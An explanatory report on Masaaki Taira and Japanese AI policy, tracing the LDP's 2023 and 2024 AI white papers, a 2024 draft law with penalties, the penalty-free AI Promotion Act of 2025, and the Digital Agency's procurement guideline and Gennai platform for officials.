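# Masaaki Taira and the Liberal Democratic Party's AI policy under Shigeru Ishiba

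## Taira's project team and the 2023 white paper

Masaaki Taira (born 1967) is a Japanese politician of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). He chaired the team that wrote the party's white papers on artificial intelligence in 2023 and 2024, and he was Digital Minister under Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba from 1 October 2024 to 21 October 2025. Before politics he ran his family's fruit and vegetable wholesale business in Tokyo. He has sat in the lower house of parliament since 2005. According to the Digital Agency's *TAIRA Masaaki* profile, he held deputy posts in the Cabinet Office covering national strategic special zones, areas where the state relaxes regulations, from 2014, and IT policy and administrative reform from 2019. In January 2022 he became chair of an LDP team on non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain records that mark a digital item as unique. The events company TEAMZ later praised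 that team's white paper as "prepared without bureaucratic intervention".

Taira held no ministerial office when his AI team published its first white paper in spring 2023. The paper was a set of party recommendations to the government and had no legal force. Taro Kono was Digital Minister at the time, and Sanae Takaichi was in charge of science and technology policy. Any influence the paper had must therefore be found in what those ministers, their colleagues and their officials did.

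### How the team worked

The LDP's standing headquarters for digital policy has issued yearly proposals under the name "Digital Nippon" since 2010. The Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル・ニッポン２０２３* (2023) credits the 2020 edition with proposing the Digital Agency, which opened in September 2021 and runs the digitalisation of Japan's administration. For the 2023 edition, the headquarters set up five project teams, which it had not done before. Taira chaired two of them, on AI and on web3 (services built on blockchains). Each team was to hear from specialists, write recommendations and press the government to turn them into policy.

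The AI team first met on 3 February 2023, about two months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. It held seven hearings by 23 March and a week later had a full draft of the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023). Speakers at the hearings included officials, the AI researchers Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, and companies such as Microsoft Japan and the British developer Stability AI. The party's second white paper, *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), lists 33 further sessions up to March 2024, the first with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 April 2023.

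The draft names a working group of four outside lawyers and a McKinsey consultant, whom the team thanked for helping to sort the issues and write the text. One of the lawyers had also spoken at the first hearing. Sanbe (2023) announced in *AI White Paper*, on his law firm's website, that the draft includes recommendations from this group.

The method was fast, and it put politicians in front of people who build the technology. But no trade union, consumer group or artists' association appears among the speakers at the seven hearings, although the team was writing about jobs, privacy and copyright. Outsiders could also see little of how the team turned testimony into text. In the Liberal Democratic Party's *デジタル社会推進本部の組織及び運営に関する提言*, young advisers to the party praised the quality of the expert talks at the digital headquarters but complained that it published almost none of its papers and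 that nobody could follow what became of the issues raised. The March draft is available on Taira's website, with "strictly confidential" still on its cover.

After the party's policy council approved the text, the AI and web3 teams took their white papers to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida on 9 May. *AI web3 White Paper*, by nishio, contains translations of the party's notice and a post by Taira announcing that both papers were "now LDP policies".

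### What the team proposed

In the first of the white paper's five parts, the team criticized the government for letting AI policy drift. The government had issued a national AI strategy in 2019 and updated it up to 2022, but for 2023 it planned only a chapter on AI in a general innovation strategy. The team wanted a new national strategy and a clearly designated body to direct AI policy, with more staff. It supported its case with international comparisons. Japan ranked 29th of 63 countries in a digital competitiveness table and last on the use of data. At a leading computer vision conference, Chinese authors accounted for 45% of papers, Americans for 21% and Japanese for 1.5%.

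The team's proposals for domestic development were more modest than its rhetoric about a "new era" might suggest. Most of the experts it consulted agreed that Japan could not easily build a competitive foundation model from its own resources in the short term. (A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks.) The team therefore recommended working with foreign models to gain experience while continuing to fund basic capability at home. It put particular emphasis on computing power, citing research that performance jumps once training uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. It argued that few Japanese companies or universities could pay for that much computing, and that the state should expand a shared facility modelled on the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), a public supercomputer for AI. It also wanted public archives opened for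 training, so that foreign and domestic models would learn more about Japan.

The third part, on the administration, has the most concrete proposals. The team asked ministries to start pilot projects at once, and its first example was drafting ministers' answers to parliament. Others were helping with legal drafting, analysing official statistics, preparing minutes of meetings, checking application forms for gaps and replying to questions from the public. The state would act as a "launch customer", buying and using new AI services early to give local governments and companies the confidence to follow. A specialist team inside government would collect examples and help other offices copy them. For cities, the team proposed easing the rules of the special zones so that a town with one or two good AI projects could qualify. At the time, applicants were expected to offer advanced services in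 about five fields.

The recommendations for business are softer: a quick study of how foundation models would affect each industry, encouragement for start-ups, help for small firms moving to cloud computing, retraining, and a chief digital officer in larger organisations. The supporting statistics are weak. One of the two sources for the claim that Japanese companies lagged in adopting AI is a consultancy survey from 2018, well before the technology that prompted the paper. BSA, the software companies' association, nevertheless thanked the team in its *Recommendations on Japan’s AI Strategy in the New Era of AI* (2023) for encouraging the government to accelerate the uptake of AI. Twenty days later, BSA spoke at one of the team's hearings.

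### The argument about regulation

Later events made the fifth part important. It depends on a distinction between soft law, meaning guidelines that the government expects companies to follow but cannot punish them for ignoring, and hard law, meaning binding duties usually backed by orders, fines or criminal penalties. Japan had chosen soft law. A timeline by CSIS (2025), a think tank in Washington, lists the government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI of March 2019, guidelines from the communications ministry that August and further guidelines from the economy ministry in January 2022. Existing laws on medicine and transport applied to AI used in those fields. Nobody in government was preparing a binding law on AI in general.

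In the draft of 30 March, the Liberal Democratic Party team questioned whether this could last, for three reasons. AI products would increasingly cross borders, the leading foundation models came mainly from American and European platforms, and the security risks of AI, including military use, were growing. The team concluded that if Japan deliberately chose a framework wholly unlike those of Europe and the United States, the risks would eventually outweigh the benefits.

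The team worried about harm, but its argument was mainly about compatibility. It stressed the risk that Japan would isolate its market by adopting rules that didn't fit with other countries'. This argument depends on Europe and the United States moving in roughly the same direction, and the team described them as cooperating on compatible laws. The Liberal Democratic Party team's 2024 white paper instead described an EU moving toward a comprehensive law and a United States relying on voluntary commitments and existing statutes. Given that difference, Japan could no longer decide how much hard law it needed just by trying to stay close to both.

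The draft also names three areas where the government should examine measures "including" legislation:

- grave violations of human rights, with examples such as the exploitation of children or disabled people, state surveillance and loss of privacy;
- national security, which took in cyberattacks, leaks of technology, disinformation and foreign AI products with a spying function;
- improper interference in democracy, from deepfakes of politicians to floods of machine-written comments on bills.

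The team asked only for an examination, and proposed no duties, penalties or threshold for deciding which companies a law would cover. Much of the same part points towards lighter regulation. The team wanted faster use of "sandboxes", in which a company can test a service under relaxed rules, and an end to "analogue" requirements for paper, visual inspection or a person on site. It doubted that statutes alone could keep up with AI, and asked for guidelines on copyright and schools.

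It is harder to judge how firmly the party stood behind the warning. The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), a slide summary of 13 April, has the same five parts and three areas, and its recommendations are almost word for word the same. It also keeps the line that Japan should reconsider its distance from Western regulation, but omits the sentence about risks outweighing benefits. Slides usually leave out reasoning, so this is weak evidence of a retreat, and the final text that the party attached to its May proposals still warns that a large gap with international rules would probably isolate Japan's AI market. Yet in the main body of those proposals, the headquarters also advised the government against uniform regulation of new technology.

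### What the government did within a year

In April 2024 the team declared its first white paper a success. The English summary, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), calls it "The Big Bang of AI in Japan". The Japanese text says on one page that most of the proposals "have been realised", but a diagram a few pages later describes them as "realised or in progress". The second claim is fairly easy to meet, since many of the proposals ask the government to promote, encourage or examine something.

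The command post is the team's best case for having influenced the government. On 11 May 2023, two days after the handover, the AI Strategy Council, a group of eight outside experts, held its first meeting at the prime minister's office. Kishida spoke last and gave instructions to the AI Strategy Team, the officials working under the council. The council's minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), show an overlap between the party's experts and the government's. Matsuo chaired the meeting, and the members included Kitano and Atsushi Okada, one of the lawyers in Taira's working group. One member, whom the minutes do not name, argued that sensible regulation of risks to human rights, security and democracy, the same risks the white paper lists, could make business more predictable. Another wanted soft law wherever possible. Two days is too short for the handover to have led to the council's creation,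 but the draft had been public since the end of March. The overlap is consistent with the team's having influenced the government, but also with a simpler explanation, that party and government called on the same small group of experts.

Money for computing did follow. In a written statement for the same meeting, the economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, promised to expand ABCI and support private developers. He said the first funds would come from the previous fiscal year's supplementary budget, so the government had the money before the white paper, which weakens the claim that the paper led to the funding. The government's use of the machines was still close to what the team had asked for. According to *How AI will transform Science, Technology and Innovation* (2024), published by the education and science ministry (MEXT), the institute that runs ABCI let developers of language models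 reserve 40 to 80 computing nodes for up to 60 days.

The team had also urged Japan to use its year as chair of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, to help write international rules. This effort became the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. G7 leaders endorsed the work in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* of 30 October 2023. The white paper was one of several influences on the process. The communications minister told the AI Strategy Council that G7 digital ministers had already agreed in late April to create a forum on generative AI. The result was soft law, since each country could decide whether to give the code legal force.

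Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), a public body that works on methods for evaluating the safety of AI, opened within the Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024, two months after Taira's Liberal Democratic Party team issued an urgent proposal. The team says the government acted in line with its proposal, and calls the institute the third of its kind in the world and the first in Asia. But Britain and the United States had announced theirs in November 2023, around the AI Safety Summit in England, so the government had a reason to act even without the party. The team probably sped up a decision that the government was already considering.

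The other large requests were less successful. The AI Strategy Council's first paper, *AIに関する暫定的な論点整理* (26 May 2023), was a tentative list of issues, and in its summary, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理（要旨）*, the members state that they kept the existing basic strategy and principles. Digital Watch's *Japan’s draft Integrated Innovation Strategy 2023* reported that plans for generative AI went into the general innovation strategy, the arrangement the team had complained about. As late as January 2026, the Cabinet Office of Japan (2026) wrote that the time had come to "build and execute a national strategy for AI".

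The ministries made partial progress in adopting AI. Kono promised in May 2023 to gather ideas for using AI and put them into practice. That November, four ministries and agencies showed Taira's team how they were using it. In April 2024 the team was still asking for guidelines on confidential information and for more people to help offices adopt the tools. The Digital Agency later introduced Gennai, its own AI platform for government staff.

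The government departed from the team's position on hard law and concentrated on the AI Guidelines for Business, which it published in April 2024. Companies cannot be fined for ignoring them. The team accepted guidelines as the basis of Japanese policy, but in the same month it asked for a minimal binding framework for the riskiest models, citing a draft law that members of its working group had presented in February. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in 2025, sets no penalties.

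## From a draft law with penalties to an Act without them

On 16 February 2024, five members of the working group attached to Taira's project team presented the team with a draft AI law, provisionally named the "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI". They were the lawyers Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada, Hayato Maruta and Masaharu Koyano, and Naoto Ikegai, a law professor at Hitotsubashi University, and they signed as volunteers from the working group. The party never adopted the draft. The Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute correctly called it a "private proposal" in *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), but newspaper readers could easily have thought it was more than that. *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, by Sugiyama and Komiya for Reuters, relayed a report that the LDP would propose a law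 that year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI.

In its slides, the Liberal Democratic Party working group used two scenarios in which Japan would lack information to argue for a law. In the first, a large American company has a serious incident and answers American and European authorities first, because they have legal powers over it, so Japan learns less and later. In the second, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process sells a service in Japan, and the Japanese government knows nothing about the model's training data or security.

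They also claimed that Europe, China and the United States were all moving to binding law, leaving Japan alone in relying on guidelines. The claim about the United States was weak even then. They conceded that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 bound only federal agencies, and relied instead on a reporting rule for cloud providers that the Commerce Department had only proposed.

### How the draft would have worked

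The state would first designate the developers covered by the law, based on the size or purpose of their foundation models. The draft set no threshold, but suggested considering the number of parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), the training data, and whether the model was general-purpose. It also left open whether companies would have to come forward, and whether the law would cover only models used in services offered in Japan. Atsumi & Sakai read the draft as not intended to cover small models or start-ups.

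A designated developer would have had seven duties:

- test AI for safety in especially high-risk areas, with its own staff and with outsiders;
- share information about risks with other companies and the government;
- invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights;
- have third parties look for vulnerabilities and report them;
- adopt a way of telling users that generative AI is in use;
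- publish what its AI can do and where its limits lie;
- promote research on the risks of AI to society.

These came from the voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made in the United States in 2023, leaving out only a promise to build AI for society's greatest challenges. The largest American developers had therefore already publicly accepted the substance. The draft added a way for Japan to check that they complied.

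The statute would have described the duties only in general terms, and companies or industry associations would have written the detailed standards, such as how often to run tests. This division of labour, known as co-regulation, already existed in Japan's law on large online platforms.

Enforcement would have gone in stages. A developer would report regularly on its compliance to the state or to a third party such as AISI. Officials would review the reports, publish their assessment and, where necessary, ask for corrections. If a developer failed in its duties or an incident occurred, officials could demand further reports and inspect its premises. The last stage was surcharges, which are fines imposed by officials, or criminal penalties. The proposal gave no amounts, and its slides were inconsistent about what would trigger a penalty. One mentions breaches of reporting duties and orders,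 another breaches of duties in general. Under the narrower version, a company that skipped a safety test and honestly reported it would have faced no penalty until it defied an order.

### What the 2024 white paper kept

Eight weeks later, on 11 April, Taira's team published the Liberal Democratic Party's second AI white paper. The team made voluntary compliance with guidelines the basis of Japanese policy, arguing that rigid rules could fall behind the technology. But it also recommended that the government create a "minimum necessary" legal framework for AI models that pose extremely high risks, drawing on the working group's ideas. It attached an outline of the draft as an annex.

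The team's endorsement was partial. In the main text it mentioned legal duties on safety and transparency but not penalties, and it left the government to decide whom the law should cover and what it should require. In the first chapter the team said only that the government needed to *consider* hard law for the riskiest AI, but in the recommendations it asked the government to establish it.

The white paper's subtitle called for Japan to become "the world's most AI-friendly country", a slogan Taira has used ever since. The team defined this as the country that best understands AI and where AI is easiest to develop and use. It saw no conflict between this aim and regulation, arguing that people use AI more when they feel safe. The slogan was therefore compatible with a law with or without penalties.

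The team also wrote that experts around the world were already warning that humans might lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), with destructive results. AGI means AI that could match people across a wide range of tasks. On 7 March the team had heard from Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who appeared with Matsuo in a session on government policy for advanced AI. The hearing may have prompted the passage on AGI, which is only one sentence long. The team soon added that worry about risk must not discourage people from using or developing AI, and it did not mention AGI in any of its recommendations.

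### The government's study group

The government was already discussing legislation before Taira's team heard the draft. Matsuo said at a meeting on 4 February 2025 that members of the AI Strategy Council had talked more often about legal arrangements since around the end of 2023 (Cabinet Office, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2025). In July 2024 the government set up a study group under the council to examine whether Japan needed an AI law. The group first met on 2 August.

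Three people who had helped write the draft sat on these panels, Tonomura and Ikegai in the study group and Okada on the council. Matsuo chaired both. The study group heard 15 experts and organisations in three sessions in August and September, including nine companies, among them Google, Microsoft and Meta. The group did not meet again until 26 December, by which time Ishiba had replaced Kishida and officials had a draft report ready.

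The panels' interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), completed on 4 February, recommended regulating by law only where the state could not expect companies to solve a problem voluntarily. The panels reasoned that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule might deter them from research and services it did not forbid. They also questioned using size to decide whom to regulate. The EU put extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the United States had used 10²⁶ as a reporting threshold, but developers were now building strong models that were not especially large. This was a difficulty for a law like the 2024 draft, which left open how to measure size.

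The panels stayed close to the draft on two points. They wanted the law to apply to foreign companies, which supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan, and to give the government a legal basis for asking companies for information. They thought even a statute without penalties would influence companies by stating their responsibilities.

In a table matching risks with existing Japanese laws, the panels listed at least one law for every risk except loss of control over AGI, for which they wrote "none". They proposed nothing specific to fill that gap.

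The public sent 4,557 comments on the draft report. About three quarters of the comments from individuals were about disinformation, regulation and related subjects. Companies and associations asked the government not to go too far with investigations and certification. Officials amended several passages but told the panels that the substance had not changed.

Jiji's *日本:国会提出予定のAI法案、人権侵害などに関わったAI事業者名を公表できるようにする方針* (2025) reported on 20 January that the government would leave penalties out of the bill and instead make it possible to publish the names of companies involved in abuses. On the same day, the new American administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The panels' December draft already favoured voluntary measures, so the revocation cannot have caused that preference, although Donald Trump's election in November may have influenced it.

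Susumu Hirano, a law professor at Chuo University and a member of the study group, has given the fullest explanation. In an interview for Science Portal's *The AI Act* (2026), he said that Japanese lawmakers generally want facts showing that a strict law is needed, and that many AI risks were still speculative. Members of the study group argued that ministries should first enforce existing laws properly and see where gaps appeared.

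### Kiuchi's bill and Taira's part in it

At the December meeting, Ishiba told Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for science and technology policy, to take the lead on the bill, with Taira and other ministers cooperating, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). Taira submitted a written statement in which he quoted his old team's slogan and supported balancing innovation with risk. The rest of the statement was about AI in public administration, including guidelines on buying and using it, which he promised for the following spring.

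In February 2025 Taira told the panels that Japan's aim of becoming the most AI-friendly country, by minimising risks and maximising benefits, was "unshakable". On neither occasion did he mention the binding framework requested in his white paper ten months earlier. Web searches found no interview in which he explains why the penalties disappeared, and no LDP proposal on the bill from 2024 or 2025. The searches did not cover the records of the Diet, Japan's parliament, which may contain an answer.

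The evidence for Taira's influence is mostly similar wording. When Ishiba ordered the bill, he said that Japan should become the easiest country in the world in which to research, develop and implement AI, which is almost exactly how Taira's team had defined "AI-friendly". The bill also gave a legal basis to the central command post for AI policy that the team had wanted since 2023. But the panels did not cite the party's draft or either white paper in their account of how Japanese policy had developed. Three of the people who wrote the draft sat on the panels and could bring its ideas into government that way. However, the minutes do not name the speakers, so readers cannot tell from them whether the three defended penalties.

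The cabinet submitted the bill on 28 February 2025. Fukuoka (2025), in *AI新法を読み解く*, called it a short law of 28 articles. In April it passed the lower house's Cabinet Committee with the votes of the LDP, its partner Komeito and two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democrats and Nippon Ishin. Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025) reported that the Communists and Reiwa voted against it. The upper house enacted the bill on 28 May, again with the support of the Constitutional Democrats and Ishin, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill on AI development, risks* (2025).

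In non-binding resolutions attached to the bill, committees in both houses asked for research on AI alignment, meaning work to make AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. Taira did not attend the AI Strategy Council's meeting on 2 June, where Ishiba and Kiuchi thanked the members for their work on the law. His deputy, Yasushi Hosaka, sent a statement that repeated the slogan.

### What a foreign developer owes

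Most of the AI Promotion Act is about the government. It creates an AI Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every minister, and requires a basic plan for AI. One Asia Lawyers (2026) wrote in a newsletter that only Article 7 effectively addresses companies.

Hirano (2025) quoted the bill's main provisions in *AI法案とAI制度研究会*. Under Article 7, businesses must try to use AI actively to become more efficient and create new industries, and must cooperate with the measures of national and local government. Under Article 13, the state prepares guidelines in keeping with international norms. Under Article 16, it gathers information, analyses cases in which improper development or use of AI has violated people's rights, and gives companies guidance and advice.

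Suppose an American company offers its most powerful model in Japan, and criminals find a way around its safeguards. The draft and the Act would treat it very differently:

| | 2024 draft law | AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers that the state designates by the size or purpose of their models | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI |
| Safety testing | A legal duty, with internal and external tests | No specific duty; the company should follow government guidelines |
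| Routine reporting | Regular reports to the state or a body such as AISI | None; the company cooperates when the government asks |
| After the incident | Demands for reports, inspections, requests for correction | Government investigation, guidance, advice and information for the public |
| If the company refuses | Possible surcharge or criminal penalty | No penalty |

The company would still have to obey other laws, such as those on privacy, and the police could pursue the criminals for fraud or for creating a computer virus. But the Act would give officials no way to compel the company to explain how its safeguards had failed. Kyodo News' *Japan's 1st law to promote safe AI use, development enacted* (2025) reported that the government could "require" companies to cooperate with investigations, which matches the wording of Article 7. But the government explained in the Diet that this is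 only a duty to make best efforts, as Hirano told Science Portal. The main pressure on the company would be publicity and its wish to stay on good terms with the government. That pressure was used in the October 2025 dispute over OpenAI's video generator Sora 2.

### The argument over penalties

Hiroki Habuka, a specialist in AI governance, had spoken to Taira's team as part of an industry association five days after the team heard the draft. In *Japan Shifting AI Strategy*, Habuka (2025) saw the interim report as a significant change of course, because the major developed economies had all seemed about to regulate AI in early 2024 and Japan now favoured a light touch. In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, Yoshinaga (2025) argued that the resulting mix of soft and hard law works effectively in Japan's legal and cultural setting.

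The panels' point about cautious Japanese companies supports that view, but only for domestic firms. If those firms follow guidelines without penalties, penalties matter most for foreign firms, and the panels acknowledged that Japan may have trouble getting foreign firms to comply. The Act is weakest in the draft's second scenario, which involves an unknown developer from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process.

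In June 2025, a member of the AI Strategy Council argued that authorities with the power to punish often hesitate to use it when a new technology raises unclear legal questions. Without penalties, the member said, officials could investigate grey areas early and companies would be less afraid to raise problems. The Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) records the argument without naming the speaker. The argument is plausible for companies that want to cooperate, but it doesn't address those that don't. The Japan News' editorial *AI Bill* (2025), published before the Diet debate, criticized the government for still putting development first and urged the parties to consider revising the bill to make it more effective.

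Some members of the Diet also criticised a duty of best efforts as too weak. Hirano replies that lawmakers can hardly define the conditions for punishing a harm that has not yet happened. That is a good argument against penalties for causing new kinds of harm. It is a weaker one against the 2024 draft, which penalised failures such as not reporting or disobeying an order, because lawmakers could have defined those without waiting for an accident.

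Hirano defends the Act but worries about companies that let AI reject job applicants and officials who rely on it for decisions. He cites, for example, a Michigan system that falsely accused people of unemployment fraud on a large scale, with an error rate of 93%. He wants ministries to enforce existing law in such cases, and expects tougher rules for particular industries if that fails. The draft would have done little about these problems because it regulated the developers of the largest models, not the employers or agencies that use AI.

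The opposition parties did not unite in calling for penalties. The two largest opposition parties listed by Japan Press Weekly voted for the bill, and the Communist Party objection it reported concerned military AI.

Public opinion is harder to reconcile with the Act. In its one-page summary of the bill, the government cited a survey by the consultancy KPMG in which 77% of Japanese respondents said AI needed regulation, compared with 67% in the United States and 56% in China. Only 13% of the Japanese respondents thought existing rules were enough to make AI safe to use. The government used these figures to show that Japan needed a new law, then told the Diet that the law was not a regulatory statute in the usual sense.

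The survey is weaker evidence for penalties on developers than the 77% suggests. The panels noted that this share was about average among the 17 countries surveyed, although the 13% was the lowest. Respondents were not asked to choose between the 2024 draft and the Act. In a separate Japanese survey of 4,000 people, the most common request to the government, at 66%, was for stronger legal measures against misuse of AI and crime. A government could meet that demand by prosecuting fraudsters more vigorously. The low confidence in existing rules challenges the panels more directly, because their approach depends on those rules.

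The Act includes a clause that lets the government revise it if necessary, and in July 2026 the cabinet promised "active and constant" review of the whole system, One Asia Lawyers reported. By then the LDP had changed its framing of the issue. A heading in its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) calls for moving from the strictness of regulation to "designing trust".

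## Taira as Digital Minister, October 2024 to October 2025

As Digital Minister, Taira headed the Digital Agency, which promotes the use of generative AI inside government, but he was not in charge of the AI bill. In office he mainly argued that the state should use AI first so that the rest of Japan would follow. His party team had similarly wanted the state to be a "launch customer" for new AI services in 2023.

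According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *ＡＩ戦略推進関係省庁会議（第 2 回）議事要旨* (2025), Taira told officials from across government on 14 May 2025 that the task was now to apply AI to social problems. He said the Digital Agency would check that AI was safe and help other ministries adopt it, and that the government's example would speed up adoption across the country.

The government also needed to save labour within its own ministries. Two days earlier, the Digital Agency had warned in a set of requests to ministries, *各府省庁DXの更なる効果発現に向けた依頼事項について* (2025), that fewer people wanted to work for the state. Between 2015 and 2024, applications for the general civil service examination for graduates fell by 32%, and those for the career-track examination by 25%.

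It is less certain that companies will follow the state. At the May meeting, the financial regulator reported that financial firms used generative AI mostly for office work such as summarising documents, and only to a limited extent for serving customers. These firms had started without waiting for the government. The state's example would probably help them most with services to the public, but the AI platform the Digital Agency launched that month was only for officials.

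Reporters asked Taira about jobs on 7 October 2025, two weeks before he left office. According to an archive's AI-generated summary of the Digital Agency's *平大臣記者会見(令和7年10月7日)* (2025), he said AI was an effective response to Japan's labour shortage, but the government would need policies for the kinds of work it affected. The shortage is a good reason to automate jobs that employers cannot fill, but it is less reassuring for an office worker whose tasks AI takes over while the vacancies are in nursing or construction. Much depends for such workers on the policies, which the summary does not describe.

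### The guideline of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, the day before the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act, an interministerial board approved the guideline Taira had promised in December on how the government buys and uses generative AI. The Digital Agency drafted it with the economy and communications ministries, according to the agency's English page, *The Guideline for Japanese Governments’ Procurements and Utilizations of Generative AI* (2025).

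The guideline covers government systems that use large language models to produce text. If a model produces both text and images, the guideline covers only the text. Officials left image and video generators for later, along with AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. They also excluded systems that handle state secrets, protected economic security information, or sensitive material on national security and public order. Ministries were to set up the new posts and reporting lines in the 2025 financial year and apply the guideline in full to systems they bought or used from April 2026.

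Each ministry must appoint a Chief AI Officer (CAIO), normally its chief digital officer or a deputy. The CAIO writes the ministry's rules for staff, arranges training, keeps track of all the ministry's generative AI systems and reports on them about every three months. The CAIO must also promote the use of AI, which creates a reason to play down the risks of projects the ministry wants.

An advisory board offers some protection against this. It consists of specialists from inside and outside government, with the Digital Agency as its secretariat and the AI Safety Institute taking part. CAIOs must report projects that are likely to be high-risk, and the board can ask about others. But it can only advise, and CAIOs ultimately decide whether a project is high-risk. The board first met on 18 September 2025, about a month before Taira left office.

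Officials must follow the guideline. AI suppliers are not directly subject to it, but ministries should include its basic requirements in their tenders. They should also consider contract terms that require a supplier to hand over data after an incident and, if necessary, accept an audit. Where a ministry uses such terms, the government has powers as a customer that the Act does not give it as a regulator, though not over developers that sell nothing to the state.

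### An example: a chatbot for citizens

Suppose a ministry wants a chatbot that tells people whether they qualify for a benefit. The officials planning it first set out what it is for, bring together colleagues who know the benefit and colleagues who know AI, and analyse the risks. They then answer four questions on a standard sheet:

- Who will use the system: the public, several ministries or one ministry?
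- Could a mistake in this kind of work do serious harm?
- Will the system handle confidential or personal information, and will it store or learn from it?
- Will an official judge each output before anyone relies on it?

Members of the public would use this chatbot, a wrong answer could cost them money, and no official would read the replies before they were sent. The guideline gives a similar case as an example of probable high risk: a system for outside users whose malfunction could seriously affect people's rights or safety. The CAIO would therefore probably classify the project as high-risk and send the board the project's purpose, safeguards and plans for quality control. The ministry could go ahead after the board gave its advice. Officials who are unsure how to classify a project can ask a helpdesk at the Digital Agency.

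The planners use a checklist of 29 requirements, some optional, for buying the chatbot. The supplier would have to limit harmful and false output, identify the model and its version, and have a procedure for incidents. Because the public will use the chatbot, it must also be clear that a machine is answering, and the answers must be free of harmful bias. A separate checklist for the contract covers matters such as whether the supplier may keep citizens' questions or train on them.

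Before launch, the planners try the chatbot on test questions, possibly with members of the public, and publish its limits and a contact point. After launch, the officials running it check samples of conversations if logs are available.

If the chatbot wrongly tells a mother that she does not qualify and she misses the deadline, the false answer counts as a "risk case" because it harmed a user. The officials running the chatbot report the case to the CAIO, and together they decide how to respond, using data from the supplier if needed. The CAIO informs the board's secretariat when the case occurs and again once the ministry has dealt with it, so that the board can advise on preventing a repeat. If personal data has leaked, the ministry's existing privacy procedures also apply.

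The section on incidents sets no deadline for these reports and does not explain how the mother could get her money. Elsewhere, the guideline lists past faults among the things a ministry might tell users, so other applicants could at least learn of the problem.

In its September 2025 slides, the board's secretariat noted that the guideline had little advice for particular uses and no examples of good practice, and suggested model disclaimers for services to the public. The Digital Agency's *第 3 回 先進的 AI 利活用アドバイザリーボード* (2026) records that ministries had reported few high-risk projects by the board's third meeting. They may have been avoiding risky uses, or CAIOs may have been judging risks leniently. One member feared that CAIOs would differ over what counts as a serious effect, and the secretariat replied that its helpdesk was limiting such differences.

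At that meeting, in March 2026, officials also presented a draft revision that would extend the guideline to images, sound and some uses of agents. Staff who built an agent that could, for example, answer emails without human review would have to report it.

### Gennai

The Digital Agency built Gennai, its AI platform for officials, in-house and opened it to its roughly 1,200 employees in May 2025. Staff can chat with a model, translate, summarise, transcribe recordings and analyse spreadsheets. Tools for administrative work include one that searches past government answers in the Diet and another, nicknamed Lawsy, that writes reports on legal questions. In March 2026 users could choose between four chat models, all American: three versions of Anthropic's Claude and one from Amazon.

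In a usage report of 29 August 2025, the Digital Agency counted about 950 users and more than 65,000 uses from May to July. That is about 70 uses per user, or roughly one per working day. The report also includes a survey of staff, but they are an unusual group to survey because their organisation built the tool and some of them are technology specialists from the private sector.

A breakdown in the Digital Agency's slides of February 2026 suggests that most of the demand for Gennai in those first months was for things that commercial chatbots also do. Chat had 717 users, compared with 378 for drafting, 324 for summarising and 305 for proofreading. None of the tools for specific administrative tasks was among the ten most popular, but this doesn't mean they failed, since fewer officials need to search Diet answers than to draft a text.

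The agency reported larger savings from using AI for other ministries. In summer 2025 the agriculture ministry surveyed rice farmers and received 8,095 replies. The Digital Agency used AI to test more than 20 of the ministry's hypotheses against the replies, and estimated that this took about three days instead of the two months one employee would have needed. For the police, the agency built a filter to find social media posts recruiting people for crimes, which cut the number of posts officers had to read to about a third. The agency gave no error rates for either job. The error rate matters a great deal for the police filter, because the filter's value depends on how many real recruitment posts it discards.

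Most of Gennai's growth came after Taira left. He had told ministries in May 2025 that the Digital Agency would spread AI to them, and in June the Ishiba cabinet approved a digital plan that called for a "Government AI". Ishiba's successor, Sanae Takaichi, set the scale and date on 19 December 2025, when she ordered that more than 100,000 officials be able to use Gennai from May 2026. Four days later her cabinet adopted the first basic plan under the AI Promotion Act. The plan aims to make AI part of officials' everyday work.

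In January 2026, 19 ministries and agencies began trials of the platform. According to Digital Agency slides from May, about 100,000 officials had access by the 29th of that month, and the agency planned to reach about 180,000. The defence, education and health ministries were among those that had not yet joined. The agency had also signed contracts with five Japanese companies to test their models on the platform.

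These figures count people with access to Gennai, and web searches found no figures from autumn 2026 on how many use it. The government set aside 4.4 billion yen for the programme in its supplementary budget for the 2025 financial year, or about 24,000 yen for each of the 180,000 officials, although the money also pays for data, specialised tools and publicity videos. From April 2027 the ministries are due to pay for Gennai from their own budgets, and their spending will be a better indication than the number of accounts of whether they find it worthwhile.

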